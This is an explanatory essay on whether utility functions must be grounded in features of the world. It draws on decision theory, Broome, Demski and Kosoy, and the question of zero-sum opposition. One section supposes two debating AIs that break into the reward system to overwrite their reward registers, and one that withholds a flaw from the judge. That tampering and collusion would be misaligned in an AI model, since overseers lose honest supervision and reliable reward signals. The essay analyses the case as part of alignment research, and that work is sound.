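# Whether utility functions must be grounded in features of the world or can be stipulated case by case

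## Utility functions and two ways of defining them

A utility function assigns a number to each way the world could be. The number measures how good that world is according to some agent, usually a person but possibly a firm or a machine. Decision theorists use these functions to represent what an agent wants and to work out what it should choose when outcomes are uncertain. They place few limits on the numbers, which leaves open whether the numbers must depend on identifiable features of the world, such as how much pain it contains, or whether someone could stipulate them case by case without any such basis.

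The question matters to an economist who infers preferences from purchases, an engineer who writes an objective for a machine and a critic who objects to somebody's priorities. All three assume that an agent's values are about something and that new cases will follow the same pattern as old ones. If the utility function is only a list of numbers stipulated case by case, that assumption has no support.

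Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, complain that rational choice theory usually takes preferences as fixed and does not explain where they come from. They propose instead that preferences rest on properties of the things preferred. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, finds this starting point natural, since someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea will usually have a reason, perhaps the taste or a craving for caffeine. But even if most preferences rest on properties, it does not follow that all of them must.

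### Worlds, outcomes and lotteries

A possible world is one complete way things could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* describes it as a "single, maximally inclusive, all-encompassing situation". A world in which one distant star never began to shine is different from ours, even if little else differs.

Decision theorists work with outcomes because nobody can survey whole worlds. Each outcome groups together many worlds whose differences don't matter to the agent, so it has to be specific in every way that does matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a choice between buying cocoa and buying lemonade for the weekend. If the buyer likes lemonade better on hot days, "I drink lemonade" is not specific enough, and the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". If it also matters who shares the drink,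 the description must include that too. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the term "concern" for a proposition that settles everything the agent ultimately cares about. Exactly one of an agent's concerns holds in any given world. Someone who cared only about being free from pain, and for whom pain was all or nothing, would have two concerns and would value all painless worlds equally.

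A lottery is a set of outcomes, each with a stated probability. Its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁ · u(O₁) + p₂ · u(O₂) + … + pₙ · u(Oₙ)

Lotteries also give the numbers their meaning. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can't tell from this ranking alone whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. But suppose the traveller is also indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability 3/4 and Amsterdam with probability 1/4. If we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has to be 3/4, and if we set them at 1 and 5, Bangkok has to be 4. Each number on the second scale is four times the corresponding number on the first, plus one, and both scales represent the same preferences.

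An agent's preferences fix a utility function only up to scale and zero point. We can multiply all the numbers by the same positive constant, and add the same constant to all of them, without changing any choice. So a utility of 0 does not mark a neutral outcome, and a utility of 5 means nothing by itself. The ratios between differences in utility stay the same, so Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's whichever numbers we pick. We also cannot compare one person's numbers with another's without further assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two travellers could share all these preferences even if one finds Cardiff a dream come true and the other finds it only the least bad option.

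Utility in this sense measures how strongly an agent wants an outcome, for whatever motive. It is not pleasure or welfare, although writers before the twentieth century often treated it as a psychological quantity of that kind. A soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save her comrades gives that outcome a high utility. The entry *utility function* on the forum LessWrong gives the example of an agent that pursues chocolate ice cream. The agent is not trying to obtain some separate thing called utility. The number only represents how strongly it pursues the ice cream relative to other things.

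### The same function as a rule and as a list

Take someone who cares about three yes-or-no matters: whether she is in pain, whether she has company and whether it is raining. Three such matters can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and for the moment each combination can stand for one world. Suppose that pain counts −5 with her, company +2 and rain −1. (The −1 is for rain as such, even when she is indoors and dry. If she minded only getting wet, the feature would be wetness.) Write p, c and r for the three features, each equal to 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. Then her utility function is

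U = −5p + 2c − r

and it gives the eight worlds these numbers:

| World | Pain | Company | Rain | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | 2 |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| 3 | no | no | no | 0 |
| 4 | no | no | yes | −1 |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | −3 |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | −4 |
| 7 | yes | no | no | −5 |
| 8 | yes | no | yes | −6 |

Doubling every number and adding 12 would make them all positive or zero. The weights would become −10, +4 and −2, so pain would still matter five times as much as rain.

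If we delete the formula and keep only the last column (2, 1, 0, −1, −3, −4, −5, −6), we have an exhaustive list, a utility function that gives the number for each case separately. Mathematically, it is the same function as before, because a function is just a pairing of inputs with numbers. A person who looked up her utilities in the list would rank every world and every lottery exactly as a person who added up the weights would. The list has eight numbers and the formula has three, a trivial difference at this size, though it grows quickly as features are added.

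Another kind of difference appears when someone changes an entry. Suppose someone changes the utility of world 6, where she has pain, company and rain, from −4 to 3 without giving a reason. World 6 is now the best of the eight, so she would give up a dry, painless day with friends for a wet, painful one.

Expected utility theory allows this. Every world still has a number, so she can compare any two of them, and her ranking contains no cycles. She can also choose between lotteries as consistently as before. For example, a coin toss between world 6 and world 7 used to have an expected utility of −4.5. It now has an expected utility of (3 − 5)/2 = −1, which makes it exactly as good as getting world 4 for certain.

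She no longer has a uniform account of her own ranking. Under the old numbers, rain always lowered utility by one unit. Under the new ones, it lowers utility by one in three of the four pairs of worlds that differ only in rain, and raises it by six in the fourth. Similarly, pain lowers utility by five in three of the pairs that differ only in pain, and raises it by two in the fourth. Company adds two, except when she is in pain in the rain, when it adds nine. World 6's number is stipulated and does not follow from the rule that covers the other worlds.

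One might reply that a slightly longer rule does cover it. The formula

U = −5p + 2c − r + 7pcr

reproduces the altered list exactly, because pcr equals 1 only when all three features are present. The added 7 is an interaction term, a number that comes in only with a particular combination of features. Such terms are often innocent. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* contains a small utility function for someone who cares about pain and about being admired: 5 for admiration without pain, 1 for both, 0 for neither and −5 for pain alone. Pain there costs four units in the presence of admiration and five in its absence, so no pair of fixed weights will yield the four numbers. Yet the pattern is easy to understand, since admiration might well take some of the edge off pain. The trouble with the 7 is that nothing comparable comes with it. It restates the exception in algebra, and anyone puzzled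 by the entry for world 6 will be equally puzzled by the term.

### What it is for utility to depend on a feature

A feature is a property or quantity that a world has and that we can specify without mentioning the utility function. Let w be a world and let g(w) be the state of the feature in that world: the amount of rain, say, or the answers to all three questions in the example. A utility function U depends only on the feature g if there is some function f such that, for every world w,

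U(w) = f(g(w))

To calculate a utility, we first use g to measure the feature in the world, then use f to convert that measurement into a utility. A utility function is feature-based if we can write it this way for some stated g.

An equivalent test, which does not mention f, is whether any two worlds with the same g also have the same U. If they do, we can construct f by giving each reading of g the utility shared by all worlds with that reading. Dietrich and List's first axiom is the corresponding condition on preferences. It requires an agent to be indifferent between any two alternatives that have the same "motivationally salient" properties, which are the properties she focuses on in forming her preferences. The condition has empirical content once we limit the number of properties. If there are at most three yes-or-no properties, an agent can have at most eight levels of preference,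 so a ninth level would refute the hypothesis.

The definition does not require f to be a sum of weights. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, an agent ranks cakes by whether they are sweet and whether they are healthy. Cakes with both properties come first, then those that are only healthy, then those that are only sweet, then those that are neither. This ranking determines her preferences without any arithmetic. It also implies that if she stops considering health, she will rank healthy and unhealthy sweet cakes equally.

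The altered list of eight numbers also passes the test. Each combination of pain, company and rain still has exactly one number, so U still depends only on those three features, though in an odd way. A function fails only if it gives different numbers to worlds that agree on all three features. For example, U would fail if it gave 2 to one world and 9 to another that differed only in whether some distant star ever shone.

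A defender could add the star to the list of features, and do the same with each later exception. In the limit, the feature becomes "being exactly this world". Then no two worlds have the same g, f is the exhaustive list under another name, and every utility function satisfies the formula. Letting g(w) be "how much the agent likes w" would also make every utility function satisfy the formula, which is why the definition of a feature rules out any mention of the utility function. The formula therefore restricts utility functions much only when g groups many worlds together, and it restricts them more the more worlds g groups. The claim that all utility functions depend on features has little content unless it specifies which features.

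### Three questions about grounding

People who ask whether a utility function is "grounded" may be asking any of three things, and the answers can differ.

People who ask whether a utility function is grounded may be asking whether its numbers follow from features of the world, in the sense that U(w) = f(g(w)), where g picks out features of world w and f assigns a number to them. This question is only about the function, and it would make sense even if no agent had ever held those values. One argument for answering yes is that if two agents have opposed goals in every possible world, there must be some quantity they disagree about.

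They may instead be asking whether anything in the agent tracks those features. Suppose a machine stores the table of eight worlds, with a column headed "rain". The heading is a string of characters, and something has to connect it with water falling from the sky. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a formal system could have meanings of their own, rather than only the meanings human readers give them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone. A programmer could write a faultless rule from rain to utility, and the machine's symbol for rain might still have no meaning of its own.

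A machine might also track the wrong thing. Suppose it has a rain gauge, and someone empties a bucket of water into the gauge on a dry day. Utility falls by one unit if the machine's utility function depends on the gauge's reading, but stays the same if the function depends on rain. Both functions fit the formula, with different choices of g, because the reading and the rain are both features of the world. But a utility function is grounded in rain itself only if tampering with the gauge, while the weather stays the same, leaves its values unchanged. The function that depends on the reading fails this condition, so it is grounded in a different feature.

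Finally, they may be asking whether the features give anyone a reason to care. If the weight on pain in the example were +5 instead of −5, the utilities would still follow from the features, and the agent's nerves would register pain just as reliably, but most people would deny that pain is a reason to seek an experience. Dietrich and List distinguish an agent's motivating reasons, the properties that actually move her, from normative reasons, the properties that ought to move her. They show that different theories of what ought to move people fit their framework equally well. A theory of self-interest counts only the properties that affect the agent, a utilitarian theory counts everyone's welfare, and a Rawlsian theory counts the resources of the worst off. All three make value depend on features, so requiring that dependence gives no basis for choosing between them.

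The features an agent cares about can be hard to identify from her choices. Schwarz imagines a drinker choosing between coffee, which comes in red cups, and peppermint tea, which comes in blue ones. A rule based only on cup colour would correctly predict her preference, although she does not care about the colour. To find out whether her utilities depend on the taste or the cup, we have to consider worlds in which the tea comes in a red cup.

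## What the axioms of rational choice leave open

Decision theorists usually justify utility functions with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. If an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms, then she acts as though she were maximising the expected value of some utility function, and the proof gives a method for finding that function. The theorem places no condition on where her preferences come from, so it does not require them to depend on features of the world.

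### From preferences to numbers

The method starts with a finite set of outcomes and the agent's preferences between all the lotteries over them, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists these axioms, in which A, B and C can be outcomes or lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
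- Continuity: if B comes between A and C in her ranking, she likes some lottery between A and C exactly as much as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, then she likes a lottery with B as a prize at least as much as the same lottery with A in B's place.

To see how these yield numbers, suppose nobody has yet written down utilities for the woman who cares about pain, company and rain. Her best world is world 1, a dry and painless day with company, and her worst is world 8, a wet and painful day alone. We set world 1 at 1 and world 8 at 0, and place the other worlds between them as we placed Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff. For each of these worlds, continuity guarantees a probability p such that she is indifferent between that world and a lottery that gives world 1 with probability p and world 8 otherwise. The world's utility is p. With her original preferences, p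 is 3/4 for world 3 (no pain, no company, no rain) and 3/8 for world 5 (pain and company, no rain).

Independence extends the numbers to lotteries. Suppose she is offered a coin toss between world 3 and world 5. Independence lets us replace each prize with the lottery she likes equally well, so she values the toss as much as a ½ × 3/4 + ½ × 3/8 = 9/16 chance of world 1, with world 8 otherwise. This step assumes that she cares only about the overall probabilities, not the number of stages in the lottery. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of world 1, and that chance is its expected utility.

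Once we choose numbers for world 1 and world 8, her indifferences fix the numbers for the other six. This is the theorem's uniqueness result, and it is why only the scale and zero point are free.

### Any list of numbers passes

The theorem also works in the other direction. Suppose we roll dice to give each of the eight worlds a number, and an agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility according to those numbers. Her preferences are complete and transitive because numbers come in an order. They satisfy Independence because a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise has the expected utility

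p · EU(A) + (1 − p) · EU(C)

and replacing A with something at least as good cannot lower this sum. They satisfy Continuity because, if EU(B) lies between EU(A) and EU(C), we can always solve for the p that makes the sum equal to EU(B).

So an agent whose utilities were assigned by rolling dice satisfies every axiom. Her utility function lists a utility for every outcome, with no rule behind the list. The theorem applies equally to her and to someone who calculates utilities by adding up weights for pain, company and rain.

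The axioms do rule out some patterns of preference between lotteries. The economist Maurice Allais found the best-known example in the early 1950s. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and four lotteries pay as follows:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
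| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 guarantees them $2,400, but prefer L3 to L4, because neither guarantees anything and L3 has the bigger prize. No utilities for $0, $2,400 and $2,500 can produce both preferences. L1 and L2 pay the same on tickets 35–100, so preferring L2 means that 0.34 · u($2,400) is greater than 0.01 · u($0) + 0.33 · u($2,500). L3 and L4 also pay the same as each other on those tickets, so preferring L3 means that 0.34 · u($2,400) is less than that sum.

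But this result assumes that $0 is the same outcome in L1 and L3. Someone who gets nothing from L1 has turned down a certain $2,400 and may feel much worse than someone who gets nothing from L3. If we treat that as a separate outcome, we can assign it a utility of −1, and assign 0 to $0 in L3 and L4, 0.95 to $2,400 and 1 to $2,500. L2 then has a higher expected utility than L1 (0.95 against 0.947), and L3 has a higher expected utility than L4 (0.33 against 0.323), so both preferences satisfy the axioms.

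### Cutting outcomes finely

Redescribing outcomes in this way is often reasonable. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but he takes the small apple over the big one because taking the big one would be rude. His choices go in a circle if the outcomes are just pieces of fruit, but not if taking the big apple and leaving the host the small one is a different outcome from taking the big apple and leaving the host an orange.

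The axioms do not limit which outcomes can be assigned utility. Suppose that a man boils his watch, posts his keys through a stranger's letterbox and sits down in the road. Let the outcomes be complete histories of the world, and give a utility of 1 to the exact history that occurred and 0 to every other. Any other action would have ruled out the only history with positive utility, so he maximised expected utility throughout. We can construct a function like this for any behaviour, including that of someone who repeatedly pays to swap one item for another until they are back with the item they started with.

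The triviality objection is that if outcomes can be divided as finely as we like, no behaviour could ever show that an agent violates the axioms. One natural response is to accept only fairly simple utility functions, a restriction that also matters to anyone trying to infer utilities from behaviour. But this restriction does not follow from the four axioms.

Describing outcomes in fine detail also creates a problem, because the theorems require preferences over a very wide range of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which derives both an agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences. Savage's options include every possible way of assigning outcomes to states of the world. If an outcome is "I drink lemonade in hot weather", some option must yield that outcome when the weather is cold. The more detail we put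 into the outcomes, the more of these impossible options the agent has to rank.

### Broome's restriction and the Humean reply

The philosopher John Broome built an argument on this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and returned to it in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). He argued against the moderate Humean view, named after David Hume, who thought it was not against reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". A moderate Humean thinks any preference is rationally acceptable as long as it is consistent with the agent's other preferences. This would include the preferences of Derek Parfit's imaginary man who does not mind future pain if it falls on a Tuesday. An extreme Humean thinks any pattern of preferences is acceptable, consistent or not.

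In Broome's example, a man called Maurice chooses staying at home over visiting Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home. These preferences seem to go in a circle. If he planned to stay at home, he would agree to swap that for mountaineering, then mountaineering for Rome, and then pay a small fee to swap Rome for home. He would end up where he started, minus the fee. Philosophers call this a money pump, and it is the usual practical argument for transitivity.

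Maurice replies that staying at home is two different outcomes, because it makes him look like a coward if the alternative was mountaineering but not if it was Rome. He can then rank his options from best to worst without a circle: staying at home instead of visiting Rome, visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home instead of mountaineering.

Broome worried that anyone could make this kind of reply. If we describe each option partly by what the agent turned down, Maurice's three choices involve six different outcomes, and each outcome appears in only one choice, so his choices cannot form a circle, whatever they are. We could assign a utility of 1 to each outcome he chooses and 0 to each he refuses, much as we gave 1 to the history in which the man boiled his watch. Transitivity would then put no limits on anyone's choices.

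As Mamou explains, Broome suggested two ways to prevent this. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Maurice could then distinguish the two ways of staying at home only if looking like a coward is a good enough reason to prefer one to the other. If it isn't, staying at home is a single outcome and his preferences are irrational. The other is to let Maurice distinguish outcomes however he likes, but require him to be indifferent between any two whose differences don't justify a preference. Either way, some preferences are irrational whatever else the agent prefers. A Humean can't accept that, so Broome concluded that she "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean."

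Broome's rule would restrict stipulation considerably. Suppose two worlds differ only in whether some distant star ever shone. If the star gives nobody a reason to prefer either world, then under the rule an agent who assigns them different utilities is irrational, even if she says the star matters to her. But the rule, as stated, would not remove every unexplained exception. When someone changed the utility of world 6 from −4 to 3, it became better than world 2, which differs only in being painless. Pain justifies a preference between the two worlds, so the rule allows us to count them as different outcomes. To object to the new number, we would also have to say which world an agent should prefer.

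Humeans have tried to keep transitivity meaningful without judging whether preferences are justified. James Dreier (1996) proposed asking Maurice whether he cares about what he is turning down. If Maurice had failed to notice the circle, or had noticed it and not cared, his preferences would be irrational. If he does care, that should show in how he ranks options he could never choose between. For example, he should prefer staying at home after turning down Rome to going mountaineering, even though nobody could offer him that choice.

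Mamou thinks this particular test fails and gives the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She is homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. For her, going to Rome is the outcome that changes with the alternatives, and she may well prefer mountaineering to staying at home whatever else is available. She would fail the test even though her reasons seem as good as Maurice's. Testing every possible comparison might fix this, but she would then have to rank many impossible options before she could count as rational.

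Mamou's own defence is that decision theory starts only after someone has described the options. A description is assumed to include everything the agent cares about. Maurice's preferences are intransitive and irrational if he cares only about where he goes, but consistent if he also cares about looking like a coward. He can't claim that both descriptions are complete. A separate theory would have to determine which one is correct. A moderate Humean makes claims only about preferences over outcomes already described, and so is not committed to any particular theory of description.

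This answers Broome's charge that the Humean must become extreme, but it doesn't solve the harder part of Broome's problem, as Mamou partly acknowledges. Transitivity limits Maurice's choices only if there is some fact about what he cares about that he can't change by redescribing his options. A Humean can say that this fact exists and is about Maurice's psychology. We could ask, for instance, whether he avoids looking like a coward in other situations. On this view, his utilities must depend on features he really cares about, but those features can be anything, including distant stars.

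### Valuing events instead of worlds

Broome and his critics disagree about how finely to divide outcomes. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski questions whether an agent needs a complete set of finely divided outcomes at all. He argues against a view he calls "reductive utility". On this view, possible worlds are roughly physical configurations of the universe, a rational agent's preferences correspond to a function from these worlds to numbers, and that function is computable. This means a computer program could read a description of a world and calculate its utility to any desired accuracy in finite time.

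One consequence is that if the world consists of quarks and the agent values beauty, the utility function must contain some way of detecting beauty in an arrangement of quarks. Demski is more concerned with the requirement that the function be computable, which rules out some simple preferences. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility for pressing a button on any day it likes, and −10 if it never presses the button. We can write its history as a string of digits, with a 0 for each day without a press and a 1 for the day of the press. A program can read the string until it finds a 1 and then print 10. But if the string is all zeros, the program never finishes, because however many zeros it has read, the next digit could still be a 1.

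Demski thinks that this could be a legitimate preference and that we should give up reductive utility to allow it. His alternative is the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965 and whose main theorem the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved. An agent in this theory assigns values directly to events, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "I press the button". She doesn't calculate them from the utilities of worlds, and there need not be any worlds. The theory assumes that every event can be divided further, for instance according to how some coin lands, so no description is ever complete.

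The values have to fit together. If A and B are incompatible events, then the value V of "A or B" is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities:

V(A or B) = [P(A) · V(A) + P(B) · V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose that A has probability 0.2 and value 10, and B has probability 0.3 and value 0. Then "A or B" has value (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.5 = 4. This value is closer to 0 than to 10 because B is more likely than A. If the probabilities were 0.4 and 0.1 instead, the value would be 8.

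So once an agent has stipulated values for A and B, she can't also stipulate a value for "A or B". The same rule applies when she divides an event. Suppose she splits A, which has value 10, into parts with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15. If she values the smaller part at 40, she has to value the larger part at 0, since (0.05 × 40 + 0.15 × 0) / 0.2 = 10. With three incompatible events, she can choose their values freely, and the averaging rule then fixes the values of the four events formed by joining them with "or".

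This limits how freely an agent can stipulate values one event at a time, but it doesn't require those values to be grounded in features of the world. Suppose the agent again raises the value of pain, company and rain together from −4 to 3 for no reason, and that pain and rain without company, which she values at −6, is equally likely. The value of "pain and rain" is the average of the two, so it has to rise from −5 to −1.5. She remains coherent as long as she makes this change and all the others required in the same way.

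The theory doesn't settle Maurice's case either. Suppose he gives staying at home a value of 6 if it doesn't make him look like a coward and 0 if it does, and gives Rome 4 and mountaineering 2. If he thinks the two ways of staying at home are equally likely, the averaging rule gives staying at home, described without that detail, a value of 3. But as Mamou points out, Maurice can still say that this description left out something he cared about.

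Preferences also determine Jeffrey-Bolker values less precisely than they determine von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same preferences can fit several combinations of probabilities and values, and these combinations can differ even on which of two events is more likely. The values are therefore not always unique up to a choice of scale and zero point.

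To evaluate the button, the agent needs only a probability that it will ever press. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press, 1/4 that it will press on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility at the start is 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls to 1/3 and its expected utility to about −3.3. After two days, they are 1/5 and −6. The agent can calculate each number without reading an infinite string. Since pressing guarantees 10, it presses at once.

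### Kosoy's objections

Vanessa Kosoy, who also researches rational agency, reviewed Demski's essay and agreed that attaching utilities to physical configurations is a problem, because an agent that learns new physics then has to rebuild its utility function. But she thinks the Jeffrey-Bolker theory offers only a hint of a solution, because it doesn't specify what language the events are described in or how the agent should revise the events' values after an observation. She also thinks we can keep utility functions, because an agent could define its utility over the things it cares about, such as people, and treat physics as a more detailed account of how those things behave.

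Kosoy is less convinced that anyone needs utility functions that a program can't compute. She also argues that valuing events doesn't always avoid the difficulty. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button gets pressed on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. We can calculate the probability of any finite sequence of days. But the probability that the button ever gets pressed is the probability that a random program eventually stops, which no program can compute. The agent can't compute its expected utility either, because it depends on that probability.

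Preferences like the one about the button can also leave an agent with no best option. Suppose pressing on day n is worth 10 − 1/n and never pressing is still worth −10. Each day is then slightly better than the one before, but an agent that always waits for a better day never presses and gets the worst result. Demski accepts this and suggests that such an agent should aim to limit its losses. He would rather have a theory that covers too many preferences than one that excludes some that people actually have.

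*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, an earlier essay on the same problem, proposes a condition that excludes the button preference. The later the agent's only press, whether on day 10, day 100 or day 1,000, the longer its history matches the one in which it never presses. The condition, called upper semicontinuity, requires that if a series of histories approaches a limit in this way and their utilities approach some number, the limit has at least that utility. The button preference violates it by giving the same high utility to pressing on any of those days and a low utility to never pressing.

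A condition like this restricts exhaustive lists over infinite histories, because a list can't give one history a much lower number than all the histories that closely resemble it, though it can still give one a higher number. For example, the function that gives 1 to the history that occurred and 0 to every other satisfies the condition. Requiring computability is stricter and excludes that function when histories are infinite, since no program could confirm in a finite time that every detail matched. But a program could check the first billion steps, so a function that gives 1 to every history matching the actual one for that long, and 0 to the rest, is computable. That function makes everything the agent did during those steps optimal.

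## Two agents exactly opposed in every possible world

The axioms of rational choice put few limits on a single agent's utilities. A separate argument for grounding concerns two agents with opposite utility functions, so that whatever one gains, the other loses. Such a pair is hard to build, because two machines competing for a prize may both assign high utility to a world their designers never considered.

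### A debate and its reward registers

Suppose two AIs, A and B, debate a question in front of a human judge. The judge presses a button to name the winner, and an automated system sends +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. Each AI has a reward register, the physical store that holds its reward. AI safety researchers hope that debates like this will help people supervise AIs that know more than people do, since each AI has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

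That reason can disappear if the rewards are not opposed. Suppose A has an even chance of winning and then notices a serious flaw in B's case that is hard to explain. If A points it out, A wins with probability 0.48, loses with probability 0.32 and leaves the judge confused with probability 0.20. If confusion counts as a draw worth 0 to each side, A expects 0.48 − 0.32 = 0.16 from speaking up and 0 from silence, so it speaks. If the designers instead penalise inconclusive debates by giving both sides −1, A expects 0.48 − 0.52 = −0.04 from speaking up, so it keeps quiet. B also prefers silence, so the judge never hears about the flaw.

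Under the original rules, one side's gain always seems to match the other's loss. But the rewards are bits in a machine's registers, and the AIs might break into the automated system and write whatever values they like. The table compares utilities defined on those registers with utilities defined on the judge's verdict.

| World | A's register | B's register | Sum | A, by verdict | B, by verdict | Sum |
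|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| B wins | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| No debate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No verdict, both registers overwritten with +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the AIs care about their registers, overwriting the registers gives both AIs the +1 reward for winning. Two evenly matched debaters expect 0 from an honest debate, so both gain by tampering. They also have no reason to stop at +1 if the registers can hold larger numbers.

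Utilities defined on the verdict sum to zero in all four worlds, but someone has to decide what counts as a verdict. The judge might faint onto the button, or somebody might force the judge's hand. The AIs remain exactly opposed whether or not such presses count, provided that the same rule applies to both. Suppose instead that A's utility function counts a forced press as a verdict and B's does not. If A wins three debates in four, A expects 0.5 from an honest debate and B expects −0.5. If they force the judge's hand onto A's button, A gets 1 and B gets 0, so both do better.

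This suggests a test for any method of grounding utilities. If the method can ground a utility function U in the world, it should also be able to ground −U, by keeping whatever connects U's numbers to the world and reversing the sign. For example, the woman who cares about pain, company and rain has the utility function −5p + 2c − r. Her exact opposite has 5p − 2c + r, and likes world 8 best, where she is alone, in pain and in the rain. Tampering with a rain gauge changes neither agent's utilities. If two agents built this way find a change that both value, the method has failed to ground at least one of their utility functions as intended.

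Defining an exactly opposed utility function is not much of a test, because every function has a negative, including the number in A's register. If B's utility were minus that number, the two agents would be exactly opposed in all four worlds, and B would try to stop A from tampering. The AIs in the table can cooperate because B cares about a different register. The test is therefore whether designers can direct two agents at the same thing, with opposite signs. This leaves open whether exact opposition proves that the utilities are grounded.

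### What exact opposition amounts to

Game theorists call a game between exactly opposed players zero-sum. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* objects that we can't add two agents' utilities without first choosing how to compare them. Its example is matching pennies, in which Alice and Bob each say "heads" or "tails", and Alice wins if they match. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the utilities always sum to 1. If we multiply Alice's utilities by 100, the sum is 100 when she wins and 1 when Bob wins. Neither player's preferences have changed, so this is still the same game.

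We can avoid the problem by defining opposition through preferences. Let V be the utility function of an agent who reverses every preference of the agent with utility function U. Whenever one of them prefers lottery L to lottery M, the other prefers M to L, and whenever one is indifferent, so is the other. Then

V = −aU + b

for some positive number a and some number b.

To prove this for a finite set of outcomes, let x be the worst outcome according to U and y the best. (If U gives every outcome the same number, V must do so too, and the result is trivial.) As before, the agent with utility function U is indifferent between any outcome z and some lottery that gives y with probability p and x otherwise, so

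U(z) = p · U(y) + (1 − p) · U(x)

Her opponent must be indifferent too, so

V(z) = p · V(y) + (1 − p) · V(x)

If we solve the first equation for p and substitute it into the second, we get V(z) = −a · U(z) + b, with

a = [V(x) − V(y)] / [U(y) − U(x)] and b = V(x) + a · U(x)

The opponent prefers x to y, so both differences in the fraction are positive, and therefore a is positive. This is the earlier uniqueness result applied to U and −V, which represent the same preferences.

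Suppose the woman with the eight worlds has an enemy who reverses all her preferences. The enemy gives her worst world, world 8, a utility of 10, and her best, world 1, a utility of −6. She gives them −6 and 2, so a = 16/8 = 2 and b = 10 − 12 = −2. These constants determine his utilities for the other six worlds. World 3, which she values at 0, must be worth −2 to him, and world 5, which she values at −3, must be worth 4.

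The proof needs the preferences to be reversed for lotteries as well as for sure outcomes. Take three outcomes with these utilities:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| V | 0 | −2 | −3 |

One agent ranks outcome 3 best, then 2, then 1, and the other ranks them in the opposite order. Yet both prefer a fair coin flip between outcomes 1 and 3 to outcome 2. The flip is worth 1.5 to the first agent and −1.5 to the second. Both also prefer any other lottery between outcomes 1 and 3 to outcome 2, as long as the probability of outcome 3 is between 1/3 and 2/3.

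We can see why by plotting each outcome as a point, with U on the horizontal axis and V on the vertical. Lotteries between outcomes 1 and 3 lie on the straight line joining them, which passes above outcome 2. If V gave outcome 2 a value of −0.5 instead, its point would lie above the line, and both agents would prefer outcome 2 to some of the lotteries. The agents are exactly opposed only if V gives outcome 2 a value of −1, which puts all three points on one downward-sloping line. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* points out that once players can randomise, a game rules out mutual gain only if its outcomes lie on such a line.

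Two people dividing a fixed amount of money can seem exactly opposed when they are not. Suppose two brothers share $100, and each one's utility is the square root of the dollars he gets. More money for one always means less for the other. But an even split gives each a utility of about 7.1, while tossing a coin for the whole sum gives each an expected utility of 5, so both prefer the even split.

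### Measuring partial opposition

Many pairs of agents are opposed over most outcomes but not all. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) propose a measure of how similar two agents' preferences are. They shift and rescale each utility function to a standard form, which removes the arbitrary choice of scale and zero point, and then measure the distance between the results. The score is 1 if the preferences are identical and 0 if they are exactly opposite.

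The method leaves open how to standardise the functions and how much weight to give each outcome. If we subtract each function's average, use ordinary Euclidean distance and weight the four debate worlds equally, the verdict utilities score 0 and the register utilities about 0.15. If we give the world with overwritten registers only 1% of the weight and split the rest equally among the other three, the register utilities score less than 0.01. The debaters then look almost perfectly opposed, although tampering is just as attractive to them as before. Sourbut and colleagues recommend giving every outcome some weight, because how a game turns out doesn't affect how far the players' preferences agree. But a low score on any such average can't rule out that there is an unlikely world both agents would work hard to reach.

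### Opposition within a game

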